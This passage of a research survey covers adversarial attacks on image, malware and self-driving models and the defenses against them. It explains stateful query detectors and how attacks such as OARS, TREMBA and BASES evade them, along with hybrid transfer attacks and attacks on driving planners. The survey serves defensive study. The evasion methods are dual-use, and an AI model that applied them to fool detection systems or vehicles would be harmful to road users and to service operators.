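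The published bound uses (1 − q)ᵈ, the probability that every value leaves its cell, instead of 1 − qᵈ, the probability that at least one does. Only one needs to leave, so the published bound is valid but much looser. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector can catch at most 99.8% of attack queries under the tighter bound when β is 0.1, but only about 7% when β is 0.15. Real detectors tolerate some differences between images, so their detection rate should fall less abruptly as β rises.

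Hooda and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the detection rate for a broad class of detectors with adjustable thresholds. This limit rises with the false-alarm rate and the typical distance between ordinary images, and falls as the attacker's noise grows. They tested two later detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, mostly on a million images from each of two collections. Catching more attacks meant more false alarms in every test, and larger attack noise made the trade-off worse.

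### MalProtect and malware

Similarity between queries is a poor sign of an attack in malware detection, where a program either uses a given function or doesn't, and an attacker can add many harmless functions at once. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) describes a detector that also checks whether a query has unusual features or differs from normal programs in general. The detector pools queries from all users because an attacker may control many accounts. When it detects an attack, it returns the label "malware", so the attacker may not realize there is a detector.

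Without a stateful defense, a black-box attacker got past the malware classifiers more than 70% of the time on average. With MalProtect, a stateful defense, the highest evasion rate was about 18%. Rashid and Such also tested a gray-box attacker who had the training data but not the model's parameters. MalProtect cut the average evasion rate from a peak of 84% to 13% on one set of Android apps, from 91% to 6% on another, and from 94% to 5% on Windows programs. Chen and colleagues' detector, adapted to malware, let through 37.5%, 69.9% and 50.3% on the same three sets.

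An attacker who knew everything about MalProtect did not do significantly better than one who knew less. But that attacker used a modified version of the gray-box attack, which removed some of the program's features at each step. A different attack might have succeeded, so the result is weak evidence of how well MalProtect would withstand the best attack possible with full knowledge.

### Adding noise to inputs and hidden features

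A query attack compares the model's answers to two slightly different images. The defender can make the comparison unreliable by adding random noise to every query. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested this defense against eight query attacks and reported that a small amount of noise neutralized most of them with almost no loss of accuracy.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explained when it should work. Write f(x) for the margin between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class. The attacker picks a random direction u and a step size μ, and estimates the gradient as

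[f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ · u

The defender adds separate noise, v₁ and v₂, of size ν to the two queries, so the attacker actually gets

[f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] / μ · u

If the defender's noise ν is much larger than the attacker's step size μ, most of the difference comes from the noise. In their analysis, the upper bound on the number of queries grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². Compared with no noise, the bound is about 6 times as high when ν equals μ and about 65 times as high when ν is five times μ. But the attacker may need fewer queries than the upper bound. In one of their tests, NES almost never failed when ν and μ were both 0.01, so the success that Byun and colleagues report for small noise probably depends on the attacker's step size.

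The attacker can respond with larger steps, but these make the gradient estimate less accurate. When Qin and colleagues increased the step size μ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the failure rate of the NES attack rose from 5.1% to 22.8%. The attacker can also send each query many times and average the answers. Cutting the noise to a tenth this way takes 100 times as many queries, and Qin and colleagues concluded that averaging helps only to a limited extent.

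More noise also makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. Qin and colleagues reduced this loss by fine-tuning the model on noisy images. Other defenses add noise to the hidden features, the values a network computes between its input and output, but according to Qin and colleagues these methods greatly reduce accuracy and take a lot of training time. All of these defenses depend on the attacker learning only from the noisy answers. Small noise may do little against a transfer attack, which doesn't use the target's answers.

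### Misleading scores

A defender can also change the scores instead of the input. If a service rounds its scores to one decimal place, a score-based attacker can't see the small improvements that guide the search. A more aggressive defense could report a higher score when the true one has fallen, which would send the search in the wrong direction. As long as "stop" keeps the highest score, honest users still get the same label.

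Defending a model by hiding its scores assumes that the attacker needs them and that honest users can do without accurate scores. The Boundary Attack needs only labels, and it succeeded every time in tests by Chen and colleagues. Hiding scores may still slow an attacker down and make the attack's queries easier to detect. Chen and colleagues designed their detector for a service that returns only labels, and had some evidence that detection is harder when the service also returns scores.

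Some defenses change the label they return when they suspect an attack. MalProtect, for example, falsely answers "malware," and Rashid and Such describe an earlier defense that gives inconsistent labels to unusual queries. Wrongly suspecting an honest user then does more harm. A malware scanner might keep the user from opening a harmless program, and a car that receives a false "stop" might brake in traffic.

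### Training against public models

Transfer attacks get around every defense that depends on interfering with queries. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *PubDef* to defend against transfer attacks. They assume that the attacker can use any public model for the same task as a surrogate but can't train one, doesn't have the target's weights or training data, and can't run a query attack. They justify the last assumption by pointing to tasks such as authentication, where a failed attempt exposes the attacker, and to services that already have defenses against query attacks.

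Such an attacker has a finite number of options, each of which pairs a public model with an attack method. The engineers compute an adversarial example xᵢ for each pair i and train the network to minimize the average of

J(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ J(θ, xᵢ, y)

where πᵢ is the weight they give to pair i. Unlike the examples in strong adversarial training, these come from fixed public models, so the engineers don't have to recompute them as the network learns.

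Sitawarin and colleagues treated the choice of weights as a game between attacker and defender. In a small version with four public models and PGD as the only attack, they first trained four networks, one against each public model. If the defender could choose only among these four networks, accuracy averaged 73.0% when both sides played their best strategy. A single network trained against all four public models reached between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy against each. For the full defense, they used three or four public models trained in different ways, such as ordinary and adversarial training, because training method most affected how well the defense generalized.

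They tested the defense with 24 public models and 11 attack methods, and reported its accuracy under the most damaging pairing of model and attack. The table compares the defense with an undefended network and with the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture on RobustBench at the time.

| Data | Accuracy | No defense | White-box adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
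| CIFAR-10 | clean | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | under transfer attack | 0.0% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | clean | 81.5% | 68.8% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | under transfer attack | 0.0% | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | clean | 80.4% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | under transfer attack | 0.0% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

These results are the best support for the black-box view, because PubDef beats white-box training both on clean images and under the attack PubDef was built for. The zeros for undefended networks also show that keeping the weights secret is not enough protection alone. But white-box training has improved since 2023. The current CIFAR-10 leader, a much larger network, comes close to RobustBench's undefended network on clean images, so the loss of clean accuracy is now a weaker argument against white-box training. PubDef's advantage also depends on limits to what the attacker can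 do, and the table doesn't cover attackers who train a surrogate on similar data or improve the transferred image with queries.

### How much secrecy helps

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker knows less about the model. A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single set of values, so its predictions come with a measure of uncertainty. One experiment targeted a simple regression model with two inputs. The gray-box attacker knew the type of model but had different data from the same source and different starting assumptions about the parameters.

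This attacker shifted the model's prediction about as well as a white-box attacker when the changes to the input were small, but much less well once they exceeded 0.3 in L2 norm. Arce and colleagues also tested attacks meant to make the model more uncertain without changing its average prediction, and found none that succeeded at any size. They took this as a sign that keeping information secret can help.

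A second experiment was less encouraging for defenders. The attacker targeted a small neural network that predicts wine quality from 11 measurements, and wanted to raise a bottle's estimated value from about 1.4 to 3. With a change of size 0.5, an attacker who didn't know the network's architecture came about as close to the target value as one who knew everything. An attacker with only a third of the training data missed by 0.73. An attacker with only the seven most informative measurements missed by 0.43, and one with only the seven least informative missed by 1.36, which was not much better than leaving the measurements unchanged.

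Keeping the data and the important inputs secret therefore helped far more than keeping the architecture secret. Rashid and Such found something similar in malware detection. One of their undefended ensembles let through at most 40% to 50% of black-box attacks, but more than 60% when the attacker had the training data. Both studies used models very different from a camera network. The wine network has a single hidden layer of three neurons, so a car manufacturer can't use its results to estimate how much protection to expect.

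### Which of these defenses suit a car

Stateful detection works best when every query has to pass through the defender's server. A car usually has to read signs on board because it can't rely on a connection. An attacker can keep his own car offline while showing it signs, and one who has extracted the weights can run millions of trials on a private copy, so the manufacturer sees none of these queries. A detector inside the car could store the queries made there, but the attacker controls the car and may be able to erase them.

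A detector such as Chen and colleagues', which treats a series of nearly identical queries as a sign of an attack, would also flag ordinary driving as an attack. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces such a series when the car waits at a light. The manufacturer could compare separate encounters with signs instead of single frames, but would then collect far less evidence about each attacker. Detection can also take too long for a moving car. With a store of 10,000 queries, MalProtect took up to 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to answer, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 6 to 8 meters in that time. A detector makes more sense for services that the manufacturer runs on its own servers.

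Noise is easier to use because the car can add it without knowing who is attacking. It would slow down an attacker who tests stickers on a real car, though changing light and viewing angles already make such tests noisy. An attacker with a private copy can remove the noise by averaging as many answers as they like, or turn it off.

A manufacturer can keep a sign-reading network's scores hidden inside the car, but a steering network's output is harder to hide because it is a number the car acts on. An attacker who can measure the steering angle can see whether each change to a sign has moved it further, much as he could with a score. The manufacturer can't falsify that number without making the car steer differently.

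Training against public models fits a car best. Because the protection is in the weights, it works offline and doesn't depend on seeing the attacker's trials. It would help most against the hobbyist's first step, designing a sticker on a downloaded network, if the manufacturer trains on stickers as well as faint changes. The benefit may be smaller for steering networks, because attacks between them often transferred poorly in tests. The hobbyist's second step, testing and improving the sticker on his own car, is a query attack, which PubDef relies on another defense to stop.

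## Why defenses fail when an attacker combines sources of information

PubDef is meant to cover only the transfer step of the hobbyist's attack, and stateful detection only the query step. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) followed earlier work on these detectors in setting transfer attacks aside as a separate problem.

An attacker who has a surrogate and can also query the target can do more than try one attack and then the other. Fix a limit on the number of queries. Let U be the set of attack procedures that use only a surrogate, Q the set that use only the target's answers, and H the set that may use both. H contains everything in U and Q, so

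min over a ∈ H of R(a) ≤ the smaller of [min over a ∈ U of R(a)] and [min over a ∈ Q of R(a)]

Engineers who test a defense against transfer attacks and query attacks separately learn only its accuracy against each one alone. Its accuracy against an attacker who combines them can be much lower, because a transfer attack that fails may still leave the image close to the boundary between two classes, where a short query attack can push it across. A proven white-box guarantee would also cover the combined attack, but a defense that works by cutting off one source of information offers no such guarantee.

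### Starting from a failed transfer

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, tested three ways of combining surrogates with queries to a target that returns its scores:

1. The attacker runs PGD on a group of surrogates and sends the result to the target. If it fails, it becomes the starting point for a query attack. The perturbation budget still counts from the original image.
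2. The attacker retrains the surrogates on the labels that the query attack has collected.
3. The attacker uses the surrogates' gradients to steer the query attack.

Only better starting points helped on all three image sets. The table shows some results for two score-based query attacks, NES and AutoZOOM. The query counts include queries spent on images where the attack failed. The perturbation budget was about 13/255. Attacks on the undefended networks aimed for the least likely class, while attacks on the adversarially trained network aimed for any wrong class.

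| Target | Query attack | Success alone | Success as a hybrid | Queries per success, alone | Queries per success, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | NES | 98.8% | 99.8% | 1,091 | 340 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | AutoZOOM | 92.9% | 98.2% | 1,203 | 276 |
| ImageNet, undefended | NES | 100% | 100% | 18,797 | 14,430 |
| ImageNet, undefended | AutoZOOM | 95.4% | 98.0% | 44,354 | 30,089 |
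| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | NES | 38.1% | 38.0% | 7,371 | 7,317 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | AutoZOOM | 64.3% | 65.3% | 2,632 | 2,532 |

Part of the reduction in queries on CIFAR-10 comes from the 63.6% of examples that fooled the undefended target immediately, which took one query each. The examples that failed to transfer also helped, because NES needed 934 queries per success when it started from them and 1,632 when it started from their original images. On ImageNet only 3.4% of the examples transferred directly, so nearly all of the reduction came from better starting points.

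With NES as the query attack, retraining the surrogates raised the transfer rate from 60.6% to 76.9% on handwritten digits but lowered it from 65.6% to 40.7% on CIFAR-10. Suya and colleagues suspected that the images from a query attack are too similar to one another to make good training data.

They found no evidence that the surrogates' gradients help steer the search. The gradients of surrogate and target were almost at right angles, so a step's effect on the surrogate's loss was a very poor predictor of its effect on the target's. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019) reports more favorable results for P-RGF, an attack that uses a surrogate's gradient to steer its queries. Against four undefended ImageNet networks, P-RGF needed between 277 and 730 queries on average to cause any wrong answer, compared with 872 to 1,255 for NES.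 Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, though, it succeeded on 22% of images and NES on 32%. Huang and Zhang explain that a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of one image and can mislead.

### Searching among changes that fool the surrogates

Huang and Zhang's own attack, TREMBA, uses surrogates to learn which kinds of change tend to fool networks. The attacker first trains a generator with two parts. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and a decoder D turns that list into a change to the image:

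δ = ε · tanh(D(z))

The output of tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the change stays within the L∞ budget. Training adjusts the generator until its changes fool the surrogates. The attacker then runs NES against the real target, but varies z instead of the pixels. In one version z has 512 numbers, whereas an ImageNet picture has about 150,000 pixel values. The resulting changes look less like random noise than PGD's. When the attacker wanted the target to classify an image as a tench, a kind of fish, the changes contained patterns like fish scales.

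When the target class was tench and the perturbation budget was 8/255, TREMBA succeeded on 96% to 99% of images against the four undefended ImageNet networks, with averages of 853 to 1,210 queries. NES alone succeeded nearly as often but needed averages of 10,276 to 14,418. When any wrong label counted as success, TREMBA needed only 61 to 183 queries. Huang and Zhang also attacked Google's commercial image-recognition service without knowing anything about its model. TREMBA changed the top label for nine out of ten images with an average of eight queries, while NES changed it for seven with an average of 245. Ten images are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results show that a surrogate can be useful even if the attacker can't check how closely it resembles the target.

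BASES, the attack introduced in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), searches over even fewer numbers. The attacker gives each surrogate i a weight wᵢ and runs a gradient attack on the weighted combination of their losses,

Σᵢ wᵢ Jᵢ(x + δ)

Each choice of weights produces one altered image. The attacker sends it to the target and adjusts the weights according to the answer, as *BlackboxBench* (2023) describes. With 20 surrogates, there are 20 weights to adjust. The paper reports that BASES fooled a wide range of models more than 90% of the time with as few as three queries, even when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. BASES can also attack models that return only labels. The surrogates have to be diverse, or there may be no set of weights that produces a change the target is vulnerable to.

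### Detectors that look for similar queries

Stateful detection assumes that attackers send many similar queries, and an attack that needs only three or eight hardly fits that assumption. Such an attack would end long before Chen and colleagues' detector had stored the 50 queries it needs. Blacklight and PIHA compare each new query with the most similar stored query, so they could in principle react to the attack's second query.

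Feng and colleagues showed that an attacker can also avoid sending similar queries. When a detector rejects a query, the attacker learns that it was too close to an earlier one. The detector has therefore become another source of information. Their method, oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), can be added to most query attacks. With NES, it works roughly like this:

1. The attacker sends copies of an image with random noise added and counts how many the detector rejects.
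2. The attacker adjusts the size of the noise by repeated halving, looking for a level that keeps rejections down to a chosen rate.
3. The attacker estimates the gradient with noise of that size. If the detector rejects a query, the attacker draws another.
4. The attacker tunes the size of each step in the same way.

The attacker doesn't need to know which detector is running, or whether there is one. The trade-off that Hooda and colleagues described helps explain why larger noise gets past the detector. Too much noise would spoil the gradient estimate, so OARS finds a workable amount by trial and error.

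The table gives the most successful attack of each kind. The blinded attacks disguised each query with a small rotation, shift and zoom. IIoT-SDA is a detector for malware on industrial devices. Feng and colleagues tested each attack on 100 samples and allowed up to 100,000 queries.

| Detector | Data | Ordinary attack | Blinded attack | OARS attack | Average queries with OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
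| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 33% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 25% | 100% | 10,551 |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 29% | 35% | 99% | 191 |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 28% | 22% | 100% | 1,892 |
| IIoT-SDA | malware | 91% | 14% | 100% | 615 |

Blacklight stopped every ordinary attack in these tests. Some attacks remained fairly weak even with OARS. HopSkipJump, for instance, succeeded only 50% of the time against Blacklight on ImageNet. But an attacker can choose whichever of the six attacks works best.

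An attacker didn't need OARS to beat Chen and colleagues' detector, which bans accounts. They could run an ordinary attack and open a new account after each ban. On average, Square Attack needed two accounts and NES needed 18, including a short test to find out how the detector works. The newer query attacks finish so quickly that banning an account after 50 similar queries does little to stop them.

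Feng and colleagues then tried to repair the detectors. Raising Blacklight's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every OARS attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they ran Blacklight and PIHA together, the best attack succeeded 95% of the time. A detector could also return random labels instead of rejecting queries, to hide from the attacker which queries it had flagged. But an attacker might notice the randomness by comparing many answers, and a user who sent the same unaltered image twice could get a wrong label.

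*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later defense, examines whole sequences of queries. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, if they are similar enough. An attack in progress produces a large, dense cluster of linked queries, even if no single pair is close enough to cause an alarm. The detector adds up the similarities in each cluster and passes clusters with unusually high totals to a small neural network trained to recognize the shape of an attack. In one of the paper's tests, 97.4% of the queries in an OARS attack got past Blacklight, but Query Provenance Analysis stopped the same kind of attack after 614 attempts.

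OARS succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 4.08% against Query Provenance Analysis, averaged over six attacks and four sets of images. Its average against PIHA, which covered three of the sets, was 87.72%. Query Provenance Analysis is a large improvement, but Li and colleagues ran OARS with its default settings, and OARS was designed for detectors that compare individual queries. They argue that an attacker who spreads the queries further apart would succeed less often, but an attack designed to break up the clusters could still do better than 4.08%.

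Query Provenance Analysis also raises fewer false alarms on ordinary video, where successive frames are nearly identical. On videos of faces, it wrongly flagged 0.23% of frames, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight and 23.66% for PIHA. If the 0.23% rate carried over to a car's camera at 30 frames a second, the detector would raise a false alarm about every 15 seconds, so it would still need adjusting for use in a car.

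Hybrid attacks are harder for this defense to detect. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has no information besides the target's answers. Their detector examines only clusters of more than 15 queries, and it took about 20 queries on average to catch an attack. The defense did worst against two attacks on CIFAR-10, which succeeded on 20% and 18% of images because they sometimes finished within ten queries. TREMBA averaged eight queries on Google's service and BASES may need only three, so neither would produce a cluster large enough to examine.

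An attacker who needs more queries could send about 20 a day and wait for the detector's daily reset. Li and colleagues calculate that an average attack of 6,721 queries would take 333 days this way, and conclude that it is impractical. At the same rate, TREMBA's 61 to 183 queries would take between three and nine days. A good surrogate can therefore reduce the number of queries enough to make an attack practical despite the detector's delays.

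### Preprocessing that the attacker doesn't know about

Most systems resize, crop or compress an image before the network sees it. This preprocessing can act as a defense if the attacker doesn't know about it. Djilani and colleagues cite a study by Sitawarin and colleagues in which preprocessing made attacks up to about seven times less effective when the attacker ignored it. Attacks designed to account for the preprocessing easily overcame it.

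A simple case shows why both results are plausible. Suppose a system shrinks a picture from 448 by 448 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping every second pixel in each direction. Three quarters of the pixels then have no effect on the output. An attacker who doesn't know this wastes queries and part of an L2 budget on them. An attacker who knows it can run the whole search on the smaller picture and copy the result back to the pixels the system keeps.

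An attacker can infer the target's preprocessing from its answers. The attacker takes an image very close to the boundary between two classes, where small changes often flip the label, and alters only the pixels that a suspected resizing step would discard. If the label never changes over many such tests, the guess is probably right. Networks often have a standard input size, so the attacker may have only a few possibilities to check.

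A sevenfold loss would still matter to an attacker with few queries, since 1,000 queries would achieve only as much as about 140 would without it. But the attacker has to identify the preprocessing only once, because every car with the same software uses the same steps. The preprocessing therefore protects only against attackers who haven't yet identified it.

### Surrogates that the defender didn't expect

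PubDef's protection depends on the attacker's surrogate resembling the public models that the engineers trained against. How much that resemblance matters depends largely on how the surrogate and the target were trained. In tests by Suya and colleagues on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 10.1% of examples transferred from ordinary surrogates and 40.7% from adversarially trained ones. Against an undefended network, 63.6% transferred from ordinary surrogates and 18.4% from adversarially trained ones.

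These results partly support PubDef's use of public models trained in different ways, but they also suggest that it might fail against a surrogate trained by some new method. Such a surrogate could have weaknesses that none of the chosen models share, and the engineers would have had no examples of them to train on. The attacker might also train a private surrogate on the target's answers, though the failure of retraining on CIFAR-10 shows that this isn't easy.

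The simpler way around PubDef is probably to use queries to correct examples made on a public surrogate. Each example that PubDef resists could still serve as the starting point for a query attack, but it is uncertain whether it would be a good one. Starting from failed transfers saved many queries against undefended networks but very few against the adversarially trained one, and PubDef's training resembles neither of theirs. PubDef would need to be tested with a hybrid attack to find out.

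### Twenty attempts with a small chance each

Transfer attacks can also succeed through repetition. Suppose each input made on a surrogate fools the target with probability 0.1. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of the first twenty fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A test that allows one attempt per image would report that this target resists 90% of attacks.

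Real attempts are usually correlated, because some signs are easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, one sign in ten is vulnerable to every attempt and the rest to none. Each attempt still has an average success rate of 0.1, but so do twenty attempts on the same sign, since the last nineteen add nothing. In a milder case, half of the signs can't be fooled and each attempt on the other half works with probability 0.2. Twenty attempts then succeed with probability

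0.5 × (1 − 0.8²⁰) ≈ 0.49

The general reason is that extra attempts help less as the chance of success on each one rises. The attacker gains too little from more attempts on easy signs to make up for the failures on hard ones. Attempts made on nearly identical surrogates have the same problem.

Correlation matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which sign is misclassified. Suya and colleagues simulated such an attacker with 1,000 images and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where about one in ten transfers worked. Trying images in random order, the attacker needed about 101 queries for ten successes. Starting with the images that had been easiest to attack on the surrogates, he needed about 20. After sending one example for every image, he could also rank the failures by how close the target's scores came to a wrong answer. Ten further successes then took 1,248 queries, compared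 with 26,336 in random order. A defender who knows only the average number of queries per success will overestimate how many this kind of attacker needs.

### What the extra information costs

Defenders can reply that every added requirement takes the attacker more time or money, or raises the risk of being detected. If defeating a defense requires diverse surrogates, hundreds of queries and a correct guess about preprocessing, the defense will still stop many people, and most real attackers prefer to save effort.

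The measured monetary costs are low, at least for online services. Feng and colleagues found that NES needs about 900 queries on CIFAR-10 without a detector and about 1,500 against Blacklight. Services charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so Blacklight added less than a dollar to the cost of each adversarial example. The largest increase was about $18, for a targeted HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet. Computing time is also modest. With 20 surrogates, BASES took about 18 seconds on one consumer graphics card to prepare each query. A targeted TREMBA attack is less convenient because it needs a separate generator for each wrong answer the attacker might want.

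Exposure is a better argument for the defender. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and, independently, exposes the attacker with probability d, after which he has to stop. The chance that he succeeds at some point is

p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]

With p at 0.1, this is 92% if d is 0.01, 53% if d is 0.1, and 18% if d is 0.5. So a defender who can't make attempts fail more often may still gain a lot by making each attempt riskier. This would help against someone who has to put stickers on public signs and wait for other people's cars, but it does very little against the hobbyist, who can test his stickers in private on his own car.

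### Where hybrid attacks fail

Hybrid attacks have done worst against strong adversarial training. In tests by Suya and colleagues, starting the query attack from adversarial examples made on ordinary surrogates saved less than 4% of the queries against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They attribute this to the network's reliance on different features of the image, which means that changes that fool an ordinary surrogate don't bring the image much closer to being misclassified. On handwritten digits, the better of their two hybrids fooled the adversarially trained network 7.5% of the time, the same rate as the query attack alone.

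An attacker can recover some of this advantage with surrogates trained the same way as the target. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained surrogates increased the saving to between 20% and 32%, and raised the success rate of the NES hybrid from 38.0% to 45.2%. Huang and Zhang also used defended surrogates to attack defended networks. Their method, TREMBA, succeeded on 43% of CIFAR-10 images and 50% of ImageNet images, while NES succeeded on 32% and 30% and used far more queries.

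The attacker first has to guess how the target was trained. Suya and colleagues could not find a single group of surrogates that worked against both ordinary and adversarially trained targets. When they combined all five of their surrogates, only 9.5% of the examples transferred to the adversarially trained network, probably because the gradient attack concentrated on the ordinary surrogates, which were easier to fool. An attacker could try each group on a few images and keep the one that works best, but this would take some extra queries.

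The defended networks in both of these studies used training methods from 2018 or earlier, and networks trained with newer methods are harder to attack. Djilani and colleagues tested BASES on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, and it succeeded only 1.26% of the time against the most robust models. The success rate rose to 12.55% when the surrogate was a recent robust model that had been published as a defense, which is still far below the 90% reported for BASES in 2022.

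## What partial knowledge of a car's driving model is worth to an attacker

A surrogate works best when it resembles its target, so almost anything an attacker learns about a car's driving model can help him. Researchers disagree about how much he could realistically learn. *Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) argues that the most common attacks assume access that a real attacker wouldn't have. It checks 14 attacks on driving tasks for four requirements. Some attacks need the model's parameters, which manufacturers guard closely. Some need its outputs, so the attacker would have to own the same recognition system. Some alter the image after the camera has taken it, which requires control of the car's internal network. Others need a physical object in the scene, and the attacker has to know which road the car will take.

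Marchiori and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should keep their architectures closed until better defenses exist. They admit that this is security by obscurity, which Kerckhoffs's principle warns against. Their paper is a short work in progress with no experiments, and they rely on an earlier study by some of the same researchers for the claim that the architecture matters most. In Arce and colleagues' wine-quality experiment, by contrast, hiding the architecture hardly helped.

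### What an attacker can find out

For some cars, the driving model is public. openpilot is a driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai that owners can add to their cars. According to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an unofficial guide to the software, anyone can download the trained weights, though not the code for the simulation model that comma.ai uses in training. The weights are enough for a white-box attack on the driving network.

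Another unofficial overview, *comma.ai openpilot*, reports more than 20,000 active devices across over 325 car models, which is a tiny share of the cars on the road. It also lists four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Each new network may weaken an attack computed on the old one, but the attacker can download the new weights. Someone who had stolen a closed model would have to steal the new version or hope the old attack still worked.

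Most manufacturers publish nothing like this, but they may build on public parts. In *What are the best open-source AI models* (2026), NVIDIA recommends its own Alpamayo 1.5 as a starting point for developers of self-driving cars. A manufacturer that took this advice would have a private model derived from one that anyone can study. The recommendation is marketing, though, and isn't evidence of what any production car uses.

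Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, assume that the networks in commercial cars are confidential. But they point out that an attacker can identify the kind of car, look up its sensors and buy the same ones. He can train a surrogate on public collections of road signs and street scenes, then test an attack in a free simulator. With enough money, he can also buy the same car.

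The attacker can get answers from the real system in the same car, but they may come slowly. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. The three that read speed limits displayed a new limit only when the car was halfway past the sign. An attacker who relies on that display gets one label per drive, with no confidence score. If each drive takes a minute, 1,000 queries take almost 17 hours. That is feasible for a patient attacker, but changes in light and position between drives would make the answers less reliable.

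Timing can also reveal part of a network's design, because layers run one after another and a deeper network usually takes longer. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (2018) describes how an attacker can estimate the number of layers from the total running time, then search automatically for an architecture that fits. The substitute came within 5% of the target's accuracy. The tests used networks similar to VGG, an old and fairly simple design. In a car, the attacker would also have to separate the network's running time from delays in the camera and the rest of the software.

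Physical access to a chip can let an attacker recover the model's weights. *Leaky Nets* (2021) reports recovering network parameters from three small microcontrollers using only measurements of their timing and power use. A driving computer is much more complicated, so the result shows that the approach can work but not how hard it would be on a car. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no effective way to reverse-engineer commercial sign-recognition systems in general.

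Knowing how a system's models are connected can help an attacker even without the weights. The attack in *AESOP* tries to slow down a chain of models by overloading it with work. With full access, it multiplied the amount of computation by up to 2,407. An attacker who knew how the models were connected and could query and time each one, but had no weights or gradients, multiplied it by up to 58. Knowing the connections helps the attacker choose which model to overload. In one traffic-monitoring system, sending extra work to the license-plate reader multiplied the computation by 1,254, while sending it to the person recognizer multiplied it by only 41. None of the systems tested drove a car, but many driving systems also chain several models together.

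### What stays hidden

Even a well-informed outsider may not have the current weights, because the manufacturer can replace them in a software update. He probably also doesn't know how the car combines data from its camera and other sensors. Chi and colleagues note that different kinds of network process camera images and the three-dimensional measurements from lidar, a laser scanner, so an adversarial example for one can't mislead both. However, Sun and colleagues cite attacks that cause matching errors in the camera and lidar data.

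An attack that fools the camera network can still fail in the planning code, which turns the networks' outputs into movement and might ignore a sign that appears in only one frame. It can also fail because the attacker normally can't see the planned route or the model's live outputs. Two attacks from 2026 show how much an attacker can do without some of this information.

### Gradients of the backbone without the planner

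Zeng and colleagues call their attack Adversarial Flow Matching (AFM). It targets driving models that contain a Transformer, a network design that relates each part of its input to the others. They write such a model as

y = φ(Φ(x), c)

Here x is the camera image, Φ is the Transformer backbone, c is other information such as a navigation command, φ is the planning part and y is the planned path. The attacker can compute gradients through Φ but not through φ.

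In this formula, the planner receives the camera's view of the road only as the features Φ(x). If the attacker changes the image to x′ and the features change slightly, the planned path changes by roughly

y′ − y ≈ A · [Φ(x′) − Φ(x)]

where A describes how strongly the planner responds to each feature. The attacker controls the part in brackets but doesn't know A. If he changes only features that the planner ignores, the car keeps to its path. But engineers train the planner to use the backbone's features, so a large change to many of them will probably move the path. The attacker can't work out in advance whether the car will turn left, turn right or stop.

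AFM therefore tries to change the features as much as possible. It gives extra weight to the lower part of the view, where the road usually is, and to the areas the backbone relies on most. To keep the image looking natural, it uses a generative model that converts the picture into a compact code and back. The attacker alters the code and the conversion step instead of individual pixels. The limits on these changes apply inside the generative model, so the results can't be compared with results under a pixel budget such as 8/255.

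Zeng and colleagues tested AFM on two research models. TransFuser combines camera and lidar data, and SimLingo builds on a public model that handles images and text. In the open-loop tests, each model planned a path from recorded images, and no car followed it. An attack counted as a success if the path would have caused a collision, left the road or strayed too far out of its lane.

With gradients from the target's own backbone, AFM succeeded on 87% of SimLingo's daytime images and 86% of its night images. On TransFuser, it succeeded on 88% of images in common scenarios and 69% in complex ones. PGD succeeded more often in all four tests, with rates between 85% and 97%, but its changes were much easier to see.

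They then ran SimLingo in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator where each movement of the car affects the next camera image. They altered one frame in ten on ten routes. Without an attack, the car completed every route. The table compares AFM with five other attacks on SimLingo. The third column gives results for images made using TransFuser and then shown to SimLingo. DiffAttack uses a generative model, while PerC-AL and NCF change colors in ways meant to look natural.

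| Attack | Success on daytime images | Success with images made on TransFuser | Average share of route completed in CARLA | Off-road rate in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.5% | 47.2% | 42.3% | 15.0% |
| PGD | 95.5% | 50.7% | 23.1% | 16.3% |
| DiffAttack | 60.0% | 48.4% | 5.1% | 18.6% |
| PerC-AL | 71.4% | 45.8% | 10.6% | 26.1% |
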